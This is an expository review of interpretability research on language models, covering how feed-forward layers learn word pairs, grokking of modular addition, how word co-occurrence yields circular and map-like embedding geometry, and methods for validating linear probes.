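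The architecture guarantees part of this result, because a feed-forward layer processes one position at a time and cannot look up the target by itself. But attention could have learned the fixed pair. When Chen and colleagues trained a model without feed-forward layers, the attention weights stored both the pair and the means of recalling the target. The architecture therefore doesn't explain why a model with a feed-forward layer stores the pair there.

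Their answer concerns noise in the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce the error on a batch of examples. Because a batch is only a sample, some of the gradient reflects real regularities and some is chance. In a batch of 512 sequences, about 256 end with the noise token, while each of the 65 possible targets is the answer in only about four. At the last position, the feed-forward layer's input always includes the trigger, so those 256 examples all strengthen the trigger's link to the noise token. An untrained attention layer averages over the whole sequence, which dilutes the trigger with characters that vary from one sequence to the next.

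Chen and colleagues proved a version of this for a simpler model, with one attention layer and a feed-forward layer that has no nonlinearity. Let α be the frequency of noise after the trigger, N the number of ordinary tokens, m the number of sequences in the first update and η the size of the step. After that update, the noise token leads every other token by roughly

feed-forward layer: η·α, with a random error of order η/√m

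attention layer: η·α/N, with a random error that includes a term of order η/m

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the feed-forward signal stands out at a moderate m, whatever the size of the vocabulary. The attention signal is N times weaker, and m has to grow in proportion to N for it to be reliable. A second theorem shows that once the feed-forward layer has learned the pair, the next update makes attention favour the target over the noise. Both theorems cover only the first steps of training, and the noise token has no meaning that a layer could have learned instead.

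### Cutting back the weights of trained models

To test whether real language models divide the work in the same way, Chen and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They applied a method called LASER to feed-forward matrices in the one-billion-parameter model. LASER uses singular value decomposition to break a weight matrix into components and keeps only the largest. When the modified model was given the text "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" as the next word fell from 50% to 3%, and that of "Spain" rose from 8% to 30%.

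They also tested 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". At 14,000 training steps, the full model gave the right name 2.3 times the probability of "the", and truncation raised this to 12.3 times. The order of learning resembled that of the artificial task. Pythia consistently predicted "the" between about 10 and 1,000 steps, and began to prefer the right name only after about 2,000.

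However, "the" is an acceptable word after "Madrid is located in". The full model continued with "the north of Spain", which is grammatical but geographically wrong, and it answered "Spain" directly when the prompt ended in "the country of". So the truncation mainly removed a preference for one way of continuing the sentence. Chen and colleagues count "Spain" as reasoning because it depends on an earlier word, though they grant that one could also call it a retrieved association. Texts about Madrid often mention Spain, so the experiment may be comparing two links learned from co-occurrence, one to the last word and one to an earlier word.

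Truncation had mixed results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one worked example in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, from 56.0% to 66.1%. With the standard eight examples, it lowered the accuracy of all three models tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 56.0% to 53.8%. These drops suggest that the discarded components held more than unhelpful word pairs.

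### Neurons for single words

Geva and colleagues had found that lower-layer neurons respond to shallow patterns, such as a repeated last word. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for an extreme case, neurons that respond to only a few tokens, in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either positive or exactly zero. They called a neuron a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared.

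Larger models have more token detectors, although one might have expected them to rely less on such narrow neurons. The largest model has 5,351. Most detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital. No layer of the largest model covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but each layer covers mostly new ones, and together they cover over 10,000. Models with at least 13 billion parameters have many detectors from the first layer. The number of three-token sequences with a dedicated neuron jumped sharply at 30 billion parameters.

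Token detectors make up only around 0.2% of the about 2.4 million feed-forward neurons in the largest OPT model. In some of that model's early layers, more than 70% of neurons were never active on 20 million tokens of text. The 350-million-parameter model has no such inactive neurons and doesn't show the same specialisation. Voita and colleagues connect this to a difference in where it applies layer normalisation, so that design choice may affect whether token detectors appear at all.

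The "weather" detector's value vector raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather" itself. Over 80% of token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that activate them. Voita and colleagues interpret this as removing the current word from the residual stream to make room for the next. This suppression also fits word statistics, since few words are followed by themselves, and so does the promotion of words that often go with "weather".

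Other neurons in the same models activate according to how far into the text the token is, regardless of the words. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten of these positional neurons together cover all 2,048 positions. Voita and colleagues conclude that only some neurons fit the description of feed-forward layers as memories, with keys that match text and values that promote words.

### Longer and longer phrases

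An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 before it. A unigram model uses only word frequency, and a bigram model uses only the previous word. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares n-gram probabilities with the predictions of 1,418 saved copies of language models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The test sentences did not occur in the models' training data.

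Early in training, the models' predictions correlated most strongly with word frequency. The correlation with bigrams peaked later, followed by trigrams and so on up to 5-grams. Larger models moved further from the short n-grams than smaller ones did. Together, word frequency, 5-gram probability and the similarity of a word's static embedding to those of its context explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions, and never less than half after the earliest steps.

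This correlation doesn't mean that half of a trained model is an n-gram table. N-gram probabilities estimate what comes next in real text, so any good predictor will agree with them to some extent. A person who understood every sentence and guessed the next word well would also produce a correlation. The shift in n-gram order is more informative because it shows that short-range statistics dominate first. But the researchers observed this shift in whole models, including Mamba, an architecture without separate feed-forward layers. They suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive cause.

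Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, link bigram prediction to particular layers. They searched trained models for a small set of parameters that could reproduce bigram predictions when all the others, except the embeddings and normalisation, were set to zero. About 10 million parameters were enough, whatever the size of the model. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings produced predictions that had a correlation of 0.96 with the bigram model's, compared with 0.63 for the full model. The full model's predictions had moved beyond bigrams long before training ended, but it still contained the parameters for predicting them, and removing those parameters badly damaged its performance.

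In the fully trained Pythia, 82% of this subnetwork was in feed-forward layers, with the largest share in the first. This is partly expected, because feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard block. The search also favoured the first feed-forward layer in untrained models, although the subnetworks it found in them matched bigrams less well. The subnetwork's location may therefore reflect the architecture and the search method as well as what the layer learned.

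### A network that learned to add

Simple associations were useful in all these cases, but Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a task where they don't help. Given two numbers a and b from 0 to 112, a one-layer transformer had to give the remainder of a + b after division by 113. In the full table of 12,769 sums, every a occurs with every answer exactly once, so knowing only one of the numbers doesn't help predict the answer. The researchers trained the transformer on 30% of the table and tested it on the rest.

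A network trained on a set of sums soon got all of them right and nearly all unseen sums wrong, as one would expect from memorisation. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking. The network could not have memorised those answers, because they were not in its training data.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares what a model learned to adding hours on a clock. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30 degrees, so adding 8 and 7 means turning 240 degrees and then another 210. The total is 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. A full turn returns to the starting point, so the final position gives the remainder after dividing by 12.

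The network does this with sines and cosines. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, the embeddings give the sine and cosine of wa and wb. The next step combines them by the rules for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. With one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right one 1. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

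The angle rules need products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb), which no weighted sum of the separate terms can produce. The feed-forward layer computes these products, with some help from attention. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula made of sines, cosines and products of two of them, all at a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the formulas, accuracy did not change. They also identified ten directions in the layer's activations, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each frequency. Removing these directions made the network do worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. Keeping only these ten halved its loss, a measure of error, on the unseen sums.

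They did not explain how the neurons produce the products. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, did so for a variant in which attention simply averages the two numbers. The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction of the half-angle w(a + b)/2, so the feed-forward layer has to double the angle. Each neuron has its own offset φ, and its contribution to the score of c is proportional to

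ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ)

The first factor is the neuron's activation, and the second comes from its value vector. With the offsets spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral equal to ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the score the network needs. Each neuron adds one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, so the doubling comes from the sum rather than from any single neuron.

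Vocabulary projection would not reveal this. For a neuron with k = 14 and no offset, the five top-scoring tokens would be 0, 8, 105, 16 and 97. An annotator might notice the multiples of 8 and record a "concept", but nothing in the list suggests addition.

Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to follow the change from memorising to calculating. At each stage of training, they removed those frequencies from the output and measured how much worse the network did on sums it had trained on. For the first 1,400 passes, the network did not depend on them. From then until about 9,400, it depended on them more and more, while its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. That accuracy rose suddenly only afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. So the general method developed gradually, well before test accuracy improved. Weight decay, a term in training that pulls all parameters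 towards zero, caused the change because the general method works with smaller weights than a memorised table. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a two-layer fully connected network without attention learned the same kind of solution. A feed-forward network can therefore learn the whole rule by itself if it receives both numbers together.

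These results are consistent with those of Chen and colleagues. Training strengthens the most consistent signal first, and in ordinary text that signal is often a word pair. This bias affects what the layer learns early and easily, but it doesn't limit what the layer can compute. In modular addition the pairs carry no information, and under the right training conditions the same type of layer learned a rule that holds for cases it wasn't trained on.

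*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the network as having learned a principle. Its number tokens have something like a conceptual role, since what follows from "8" and "7" obeys the rule of addition. But they have no reference, because nothing connects any token to a quantity of things. Training would have gone the same way with 113 names of fruit in place of the numbers.

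### From small networks to large ones

Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took much manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. Still, parts of the mechanism seem to carry over to language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied ordinary addition of numbers up to 99 in three language models with six to eight billion parameters. They found that the models represent a number by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and on a straight line that tracks its size.

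In GPT-J, the model Kantamneni and Tegmark examined most closely, attention heads bring the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then contribute most to forming the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into a prediction. To test this, the researchers ran the model on one sum and inserted the state for a number from another sum. A state rebuilt from only the circles and the line raised the score of the other sum's answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real state. The circles and the line did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so they are probably not the whole representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also mention a rival account, in which individual neurons apply many separate rules of thumb instead of a single algorithm.

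The delay between memorising and generalising in grokking may carry over less well to large language models. When Nanda and colleagues trained their network on enough of the addition table, the delay disappeared, and performance on seen and unseen sums improved together. Large language models train on vast amounts of varied text and see much of it only a few times, so there is less reason to expect a long period of pure memorisation followed by a sudden improvement on unseen text.

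The feed-forward layers of language models contain both memorised and general material. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split feed-forward matrices in OLMo-2 7B, an open model, into components. They ranked the components by how sharply the model's error would curve if they changed, averaged over many texts. Components that many inputs share rank high, while those that matter for only a few inputs rank low because their effects disappear in the average. The researchers then removed the low-ranking components from three layers and measured how much of its original performance the model kept.

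| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for the chief executives of companies but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries. Logical reasoning was preserved, so it either depends on the widely shared components or takes place elsewhere in the model. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

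Arithmetic is harder to explain because it resembles recitation more than logic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its sums, or may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other inputs use. The circles in GPT-J support the second explanation, but GPT-J is a different model and was tested only on numbers of at most two digits.

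## How word co-occurrence produces maps, timelines and circles

GPT-J and the modular addition network use circles to do arithmetic. Language models also arrange the twelve months in a circle, historical years along a curve and places roughly as on a map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives all three shapes from a table of how often pairs of words occur together, so the shapes alone do not show that the models have worked out how time and space are organised.

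### From pair counts to coordinates

The table is a normalised co-occurrence matrix, with one row and one column for every word. Its entry for words i and j is

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j)] / [½·(P(i, j) + P(i)·P(j))]

An entry of 0 means the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and all entries lie between −2 and 2. When words co-occur about as often as chance predicts, the entry almost equals the PMI with a natural logarithm. For example, a pair that co-occurs 1.5 times as often as chance predicts has an entry of 0.4 and a PMI of 0.405. "Grape" and "wine" co-occur eight times as often as chance predicts, and their entry is 1.56 while their PMI is 2.08, so the formula gives very strong associations lower values than PMI does.

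Word2vec, which compresses a table of PMI values, also approximately compresses this one. The best compression uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the vocabulary, and a large eigenvalue means the pattern accounts for a lot of the table. An embedding with d dimensions keeps the d strongest patterns. A word's coordinate on each one is its entry in the eigenvector multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value.

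One can therefore compute the geometry from the counts, without training a network. This usually requires a computer, but Karkada and colleagues found a case that can be solved by hand.

### Why a symmetry produces waves

They assume that for certain groups of words, the entry for a pair in the co-occurrence table depends only on the distance between the two items in time or space. January and February should co-occur about as much as November and December, or December and January. This is called translation symmetry, because moving every month forward by the same number of steps leaves the table unchanged. Real text comes close to this. A follow-up study, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026), used a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia and predicted the entry for each pair of months from the average for all pairs the same distance apart.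 The averages explained 87% of the variation.

Let C(a) be the entry for two items that are a steps apart on a ring. Give each item a value from a wave, cos(kx), where x is its position and k is how far the wave turns with each step. Multiplying by the matrix replaces each value with a weighted sum of all the values, where an item a steps away has weight C(a). The items a steps to either side have the same weight, and their values add up to

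cos(k(x + a)) + cos(k(x − a)) = 2·cos(ka)·cos(kx)

This is the old value, cos(kx), times a number that does not depend on x. The matrix therefore only rescales the wave, which makes the wave an eigenvector. The same is true of sin(kx), and both have the eigenvalue

λ(k) = Σ C(a)·cos(ka), summed over every item on the ring

The sine and cosine have equal eigenvalues, so they normally appear in the embedding together. An item with coordinates proportional to cos(kx) and sin(kx) lies on a circle.

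Four seasons are enough to see this. Suppose each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. In terms of counts, that means three times chance, 1.5 times chance and exactly chance. The matrix has four eigenvectors:

| Turn per step | Winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.8 |
| 90° (cosine) | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
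| 90° (sine) | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 |
| 180° | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 0.4 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2 |

The constant pattern gives all four seasons the same coordinate, so subtracting the average vector removes it. After scaling to length 1, the two patterns with eigenvalue 1 put winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71). These are the corners of a square, in the order of the year. The last pattern adds a small third coordinate, 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn, which bends the square into a saddle. Researchers have found the same saddle, which they call a Pringle, in how language models represent the months.

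The square appears only because neighbouring seasons co-occur more than opposite ones. If every pair of different seasons had an entry of 0.4, the three eigenvalues after the first would all be 0.6. The seasons would then sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, all equally far apart and in no particular order.

The co-occurrence of two months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. Slow waves therefore have larger eigenvalues than fast ones, so the circle that turns once a year dominates. In the embeddings that Storan and colleagues computed, the median angle between neighbouring months was 31°, compared with 30° on a perfect circle.

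### Timelines, maps and categories

Years don't wrap around, so the calculation must account for the two ends. The patterns are still waves, but they no longer fit a whole number of times into the period. The slowest rises through most of the period, and the next is high in the middle and low at both ends. Together they trace an open horseshoe, and faster waves add ripples to it. Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curve closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute these to the many articles about those wars, which disturb the symmetry.

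The theory also explains why a linear formula can recover a year or a latitude from a model's internal vectors, as other researchers have done with Llama-2. A weighted sum of a few slow waves can approximate a straight line, and each additional wave improves the approximation.

An earlier paper, *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009), estimated the positions of 50 large American cities from the contexts in which newspapers mentioned them. The estimated maps correlated with the real one at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal* but only 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Karkada and colleagues' theory explains the form of such maps. American states are too unevenly spaced for the eigenvectors to be worked out on paper, so the researchers built a table for the 48 contiguous states in which co-occurrence depended only on distance, and computed its eigenvectors numerically.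 The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, and so do those of word embeddings and of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

The match is looser for the states than for the months. The researchers chose the table's two parameters by eye, although they report that the patterns hardly depend on them. They also left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which distinguished states with two-token names, such as West Virginia.

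As Storan and colleagues point out, many groups of words have no such symmetry. Drinks, for example, don't lie on a ring or a line. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) gives a related theory for categories. It uses WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. Words that are close together in the tree co-occur more often. From this and some mild conditions, Nava and Wyart proved that the leading eigenvectors separate the broad branches first and then progressively finer ones. They found this structure in word2vec and in the output embeddings of Gemma 2B.

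This is relevant to the GPT-2 drinks list, which is coherent partly because of the output embeddings. Nava and Wyart conclude that such geometry can arise without a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

### Erasing the months' own counts

One might expect the circle of months to disappear without the counts for pairs like "January" and "February". In its abstract, the paper by Karkada and colleagues describes a test of this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. What the researchers actually did was edit the table, setting every entry between two months to 0, the value for chance. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words from English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the entries that the researchers had erased. (They left "May" out when they computed the axes of the plot, because "may"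 is also a common verb.)

Their explanation is that the time of year affects many other words. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The time of year is a latent variable, a quantity that does not appear in the table but influences many of its entries. In their model, each seasonal word i has a time tᵢ at which it is most common. Its probability at time t is P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is a bump that is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If the words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over the year gives

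P(i, j) = P(i)·P(j)·(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K measures how much the two bumps overlap. Translation symmetry now follows from the model, so it needs no separate assumption. Every seasonal word also contributes to the same few waves, whose eigenvalues grow with the number of such words. The edit changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. In the model, the researchers proved that an edit of fixed size has no effect on the leading eigenvectors in the limit of very many seasonal words.

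The four seasons can illustrate this too. For each season, we add ten words, such as "snow" and "ski" for winter, with exactly the same entries as the season's name. We then set all 16 entries among the four names to 0. A three-dimensional embedding still puts the names at the corners of a square, 92% as large as before the edit. With only one added word per season, the square is 67% as large. This depends on compression, because in the theory an embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the zeros.

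Karkada and colleagues also tried a tiny table with the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without the counts between months. They could recover the order of the months from this table, but not from one with the number words "one" to "seventeen". They had chosen the seasonal words whose vectors lined up most strongly with the circle of months, so the test shows that other words contain information about the months' order, but not that any ten words about the weather would be enough.

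In an earlier experiment, *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) studied analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". When they deleted all known examples of a relation from the training text, the embeddings completed analogies of that kind only slightly less well. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) offers the same type of explanation for analogies, with two-valued attributes such as singular and plural in place of the season.

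"Coffee" and "tea" are similar mostly because they appear near the same words. The place of "January" on the circle also comes mostly from the words it shares with nearby months, which are words for the weather and for what people do at that time of year.

### Proofs for word embeddings, observations for language models

The proofs all concern word2vec-type embeddings. For transformers, Karkada and colleagues only observed similar shapes. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the residual stream after each block, where the months formed a circle much like the predicted one. The explanation plausibly carries over, since language models match short-range word statistics early in training, but there is no proof that a transformer must learn this geometry. The experiment also does not show which component produced the circle, because every layer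 adds to the residual stream.

The transformer went beyond the theory in one respect. When the prompt was just the name of a month, "May" stayed out of line with the circle at every layer. When the full sentence made clear that "May" was a month, the distortion faded from layer to layer, a correction that a static embedding cannot make.

The night sky is a harder case. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven large open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the seven models, a linear formula fitted to the other objects could locate an object left out of the fit on the celestial sphere, with a median error as low as 12° to 21°. The signal was much weaker with prompts on other topics, such as an object's age or discovery. Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether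 co-occurrence could explain the sphere.

Storan and colleagues found that word co-occurrence could at least partly reproduce the positions of objects in the sky. They computed embeddings from four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 words and rotated the result to fit the real sky. The average cosine similarity between an object's position in the embedding and its true direction was 0.55, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the objects and 0.92 for Mistral Large 2, one of the seven models. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would close the gap with Mistral. However, they had chosen the four guides from 24 astronomy books because the guides' word counts tracked positions in the sky. The result shows that such text can produce a sphere, but it doesn't establish that Mistral's sphere arose this way. In the general Wikipedia sample, co-occurrence had almost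 no relation to position, because most uses of the names there had nothing to do with the sky.

A circle in a model can have more than one origin. The modular addition network learned circles because they helped it add, but the months form a circle because of how often pairs of words occur together, even in an embedding that does no calculation. A language model might get its circle of months from word statistics and also use it to work out which month comes five months after November, but the shape alone doesn't show whether it does.

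### Word statistics and the world

One reading of these results is that finding the circle inside a language model is not evidence that it has a model of the world beyond word statistics, because a table of pair counts and some linear algebra are enough to produce the circle. This requires no component for calendars and no knowledge that months are periods of time.

But the counts have this shape because of facts about the world. Winter returns every year, skiing needs snow, and people write about both. The timeline has kinks because two world wars happened and people wrote a great deal about them. Someone with only the table could learn which months are neighbours and roughly which cities are close together. The information is distributional, since it consists of facts about which words occur together, but it is also information about the world. Showing that a vector is distributional therefore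 does not show that it contains no information about what the words stand for.

Word counts can reflect geography indirectly. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) looked for words whose static embeddings were closest to those of places further east, west, north or south. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and western ones to the names of American universities. Southern places were closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". No single word had a correlation above 0.45 with latitude or longitude, and none of them refers to a coordinate. British spelling is a clue to longitude in this set of places, although the two have no intrinsic connection.

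Pair counts also leave out direction. The entry for March and April is the same as the entry for April and March, and a mirror image of the circle has the same dot products. The counts among the months would therefore be the same if the year ran backwards. Similarly, *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) notes that earlier maps derived from text did not distinguish north from south or east from west. A language model can also learn from word order, so it may still pick up direction. But the circle alone is not enough to show that "April" has a conceptual role, because the inference from "it was March last month" to "it is April now" depends on direction.

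Co-occurrence counts reflect what the texts describe, whether or not it exists. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) showed that co-occurrences of city names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predict where the cities lie on the map of Middle-earth. Word statistics are informative about the actual world only to the extent that the writers described it correctly.

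Karkada and colleagues go further and say that models which arrange hues in a colour wheel have developed "a form of perceptual grounding" from text alone. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is more cautious. It expects co-occurrence to mirror the structure of the world in limited domains, but warns that word statistics may not match colour similarity perfectly. Even a perfect wheel would determine only how the colours relate to one another. If co-occurrence depended only on distance around the wheel, shifting every word's meaning a quarter-turn round it would leave the table of colour-word co-occurrences unchanged. Associations with "blood" and "grass" rule out some of these shifts, but only by relating the colour words to more words.

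## What a successful probe shows

Berdnikov and Liokumovich found their celestial sphere by fitting a probe, a formula that predicts a property (here, an object's position) from a model's internal state. Researchers have also trained probes for parts of speech, latitude, dates, emotions and truth. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't represent the property, though researchers have often taken success as evidence that it does.

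### How probing works

Let X be a text, φ(X) a vector that the model computes from it, and Y a property of the text, such as whether its last word names a drink. Researchers choose a family of functions, for example all linear ones, and use labelled examples to find the one that best predicts Y from φ(X). Then they measure how well it predicts Y on new examples. They do not change the language model.

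For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes w·φ(X) + b and predicts yes if the result is positive. The toy model used earlier to explain sub-updates had "coffee" at (1, 0), "tea" at (0.9, 0.1), "river" at (0, 1) and "rock" at (−0.5, 0.5). With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, their scores are 1, 0.8, −1 and −1, so the probe separates the drinks from the rest. A new word, "soda", at (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.5 and is correctly classified as a drink. The probe succeeds because "soda" is close to "coffee" and "tea", and it would succeed whatever the reason they are close.

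For a number such as latitude, the usual choice is ridge regression, which finds the w that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·φᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training examples. Researchers usually report the result as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. A probe that does worse than guessing the mean has a negative R².

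### Random labels as a control

A large enough probe can learn a task by itself, as long as the vectors let it tell words apart. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. In their part-of-speech experiment, "dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" always as an adjective, whatever the sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

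They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built on an older type of network than the transformer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with one small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on real parts of speech, but it memorised nearly all the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised many of them.

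Selectivity can also change which layer seems to encode a property better. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's accuracy was 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to recover there. They also replaced ELMo's trained upper layers with an untrained network that still received ELMo's word embeddings. The linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this network, so most of its accuracy did not depend on what the trained layers had learned.

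Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to a different confound. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. The study therefore trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis did better than these.

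### Information and usable information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes it. They define the amount of information that a representation R holds about a property T as the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Any probe's performance gives a lower limit on this quantity, and a better probe gives a closer one. On this view there is no reason to prefer simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. Choosing probes for high selectivity also favours those that are bad at memorising, though memorising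 words is part of knowing a language.

They then proved a result that made probing itself look doubtful. Suppose that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. In principle, one could then work back from the vectors to the sentence S. Since processing can lose information but never add any,

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

and the two quantities must be equal. BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the parts of speech as the sentence does. The same argument applies to an untrained network that keeps different sentences apart. So it says very little about a model that its states contain information about drinks, because the text it was given contains that information too.

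A model can make information easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues replied in *Conditional probing* (2021) with the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version but is much less useful. They therefore measure only the information that a chosen family of functions can use. By this measure, a layer can increase the usable information without adding to the total.

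One reason to use linear probes on transformers is that a feed-forward neuron starts by taking the dot product of its input with a key vector, just as a linear probe does with its weights. If a linear probe can detect a property in the residual stream, a neuron in the next feed-forward layer could in principle respond to the same direction, but the probe's success doesn't show that any neuron does.

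*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe. A probe that has to memorise many arbitrary labels takes more bits to describe, so researchers do not need to tune the probe for selectivity.

### What does context add?

Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT with fastText, a kind of static embedding. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with a multilingual version of BERT. BERT improved on fastText in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the measured gain was slightly negative. A true negative gain is impossible in theory, and the researchers attribute the result to limited training data. They also tested labels for grammatical relations such as subject and object, which depend more on context. BERT did better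 on these in every language, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

Simply subtracting the baseline's score has a flaw. Imagine a layer that stores a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous. Most words are not, so a probe on this layer would do worse than one on static embeddings, although the layer holds exactly what the static embeddings lack. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline B to both probes:

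Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here Perf is the probe's performance. One probe receives the baseline and the model's state side by side, and the other receives the baseline with zeros in place of the state. The difference between their performances measures what the state adds to the baseline. In RoBERTa, ordinary comparisons suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing and found that only the part already available in the input embeddings fades. The part that depends on context remains usable into much later layers.

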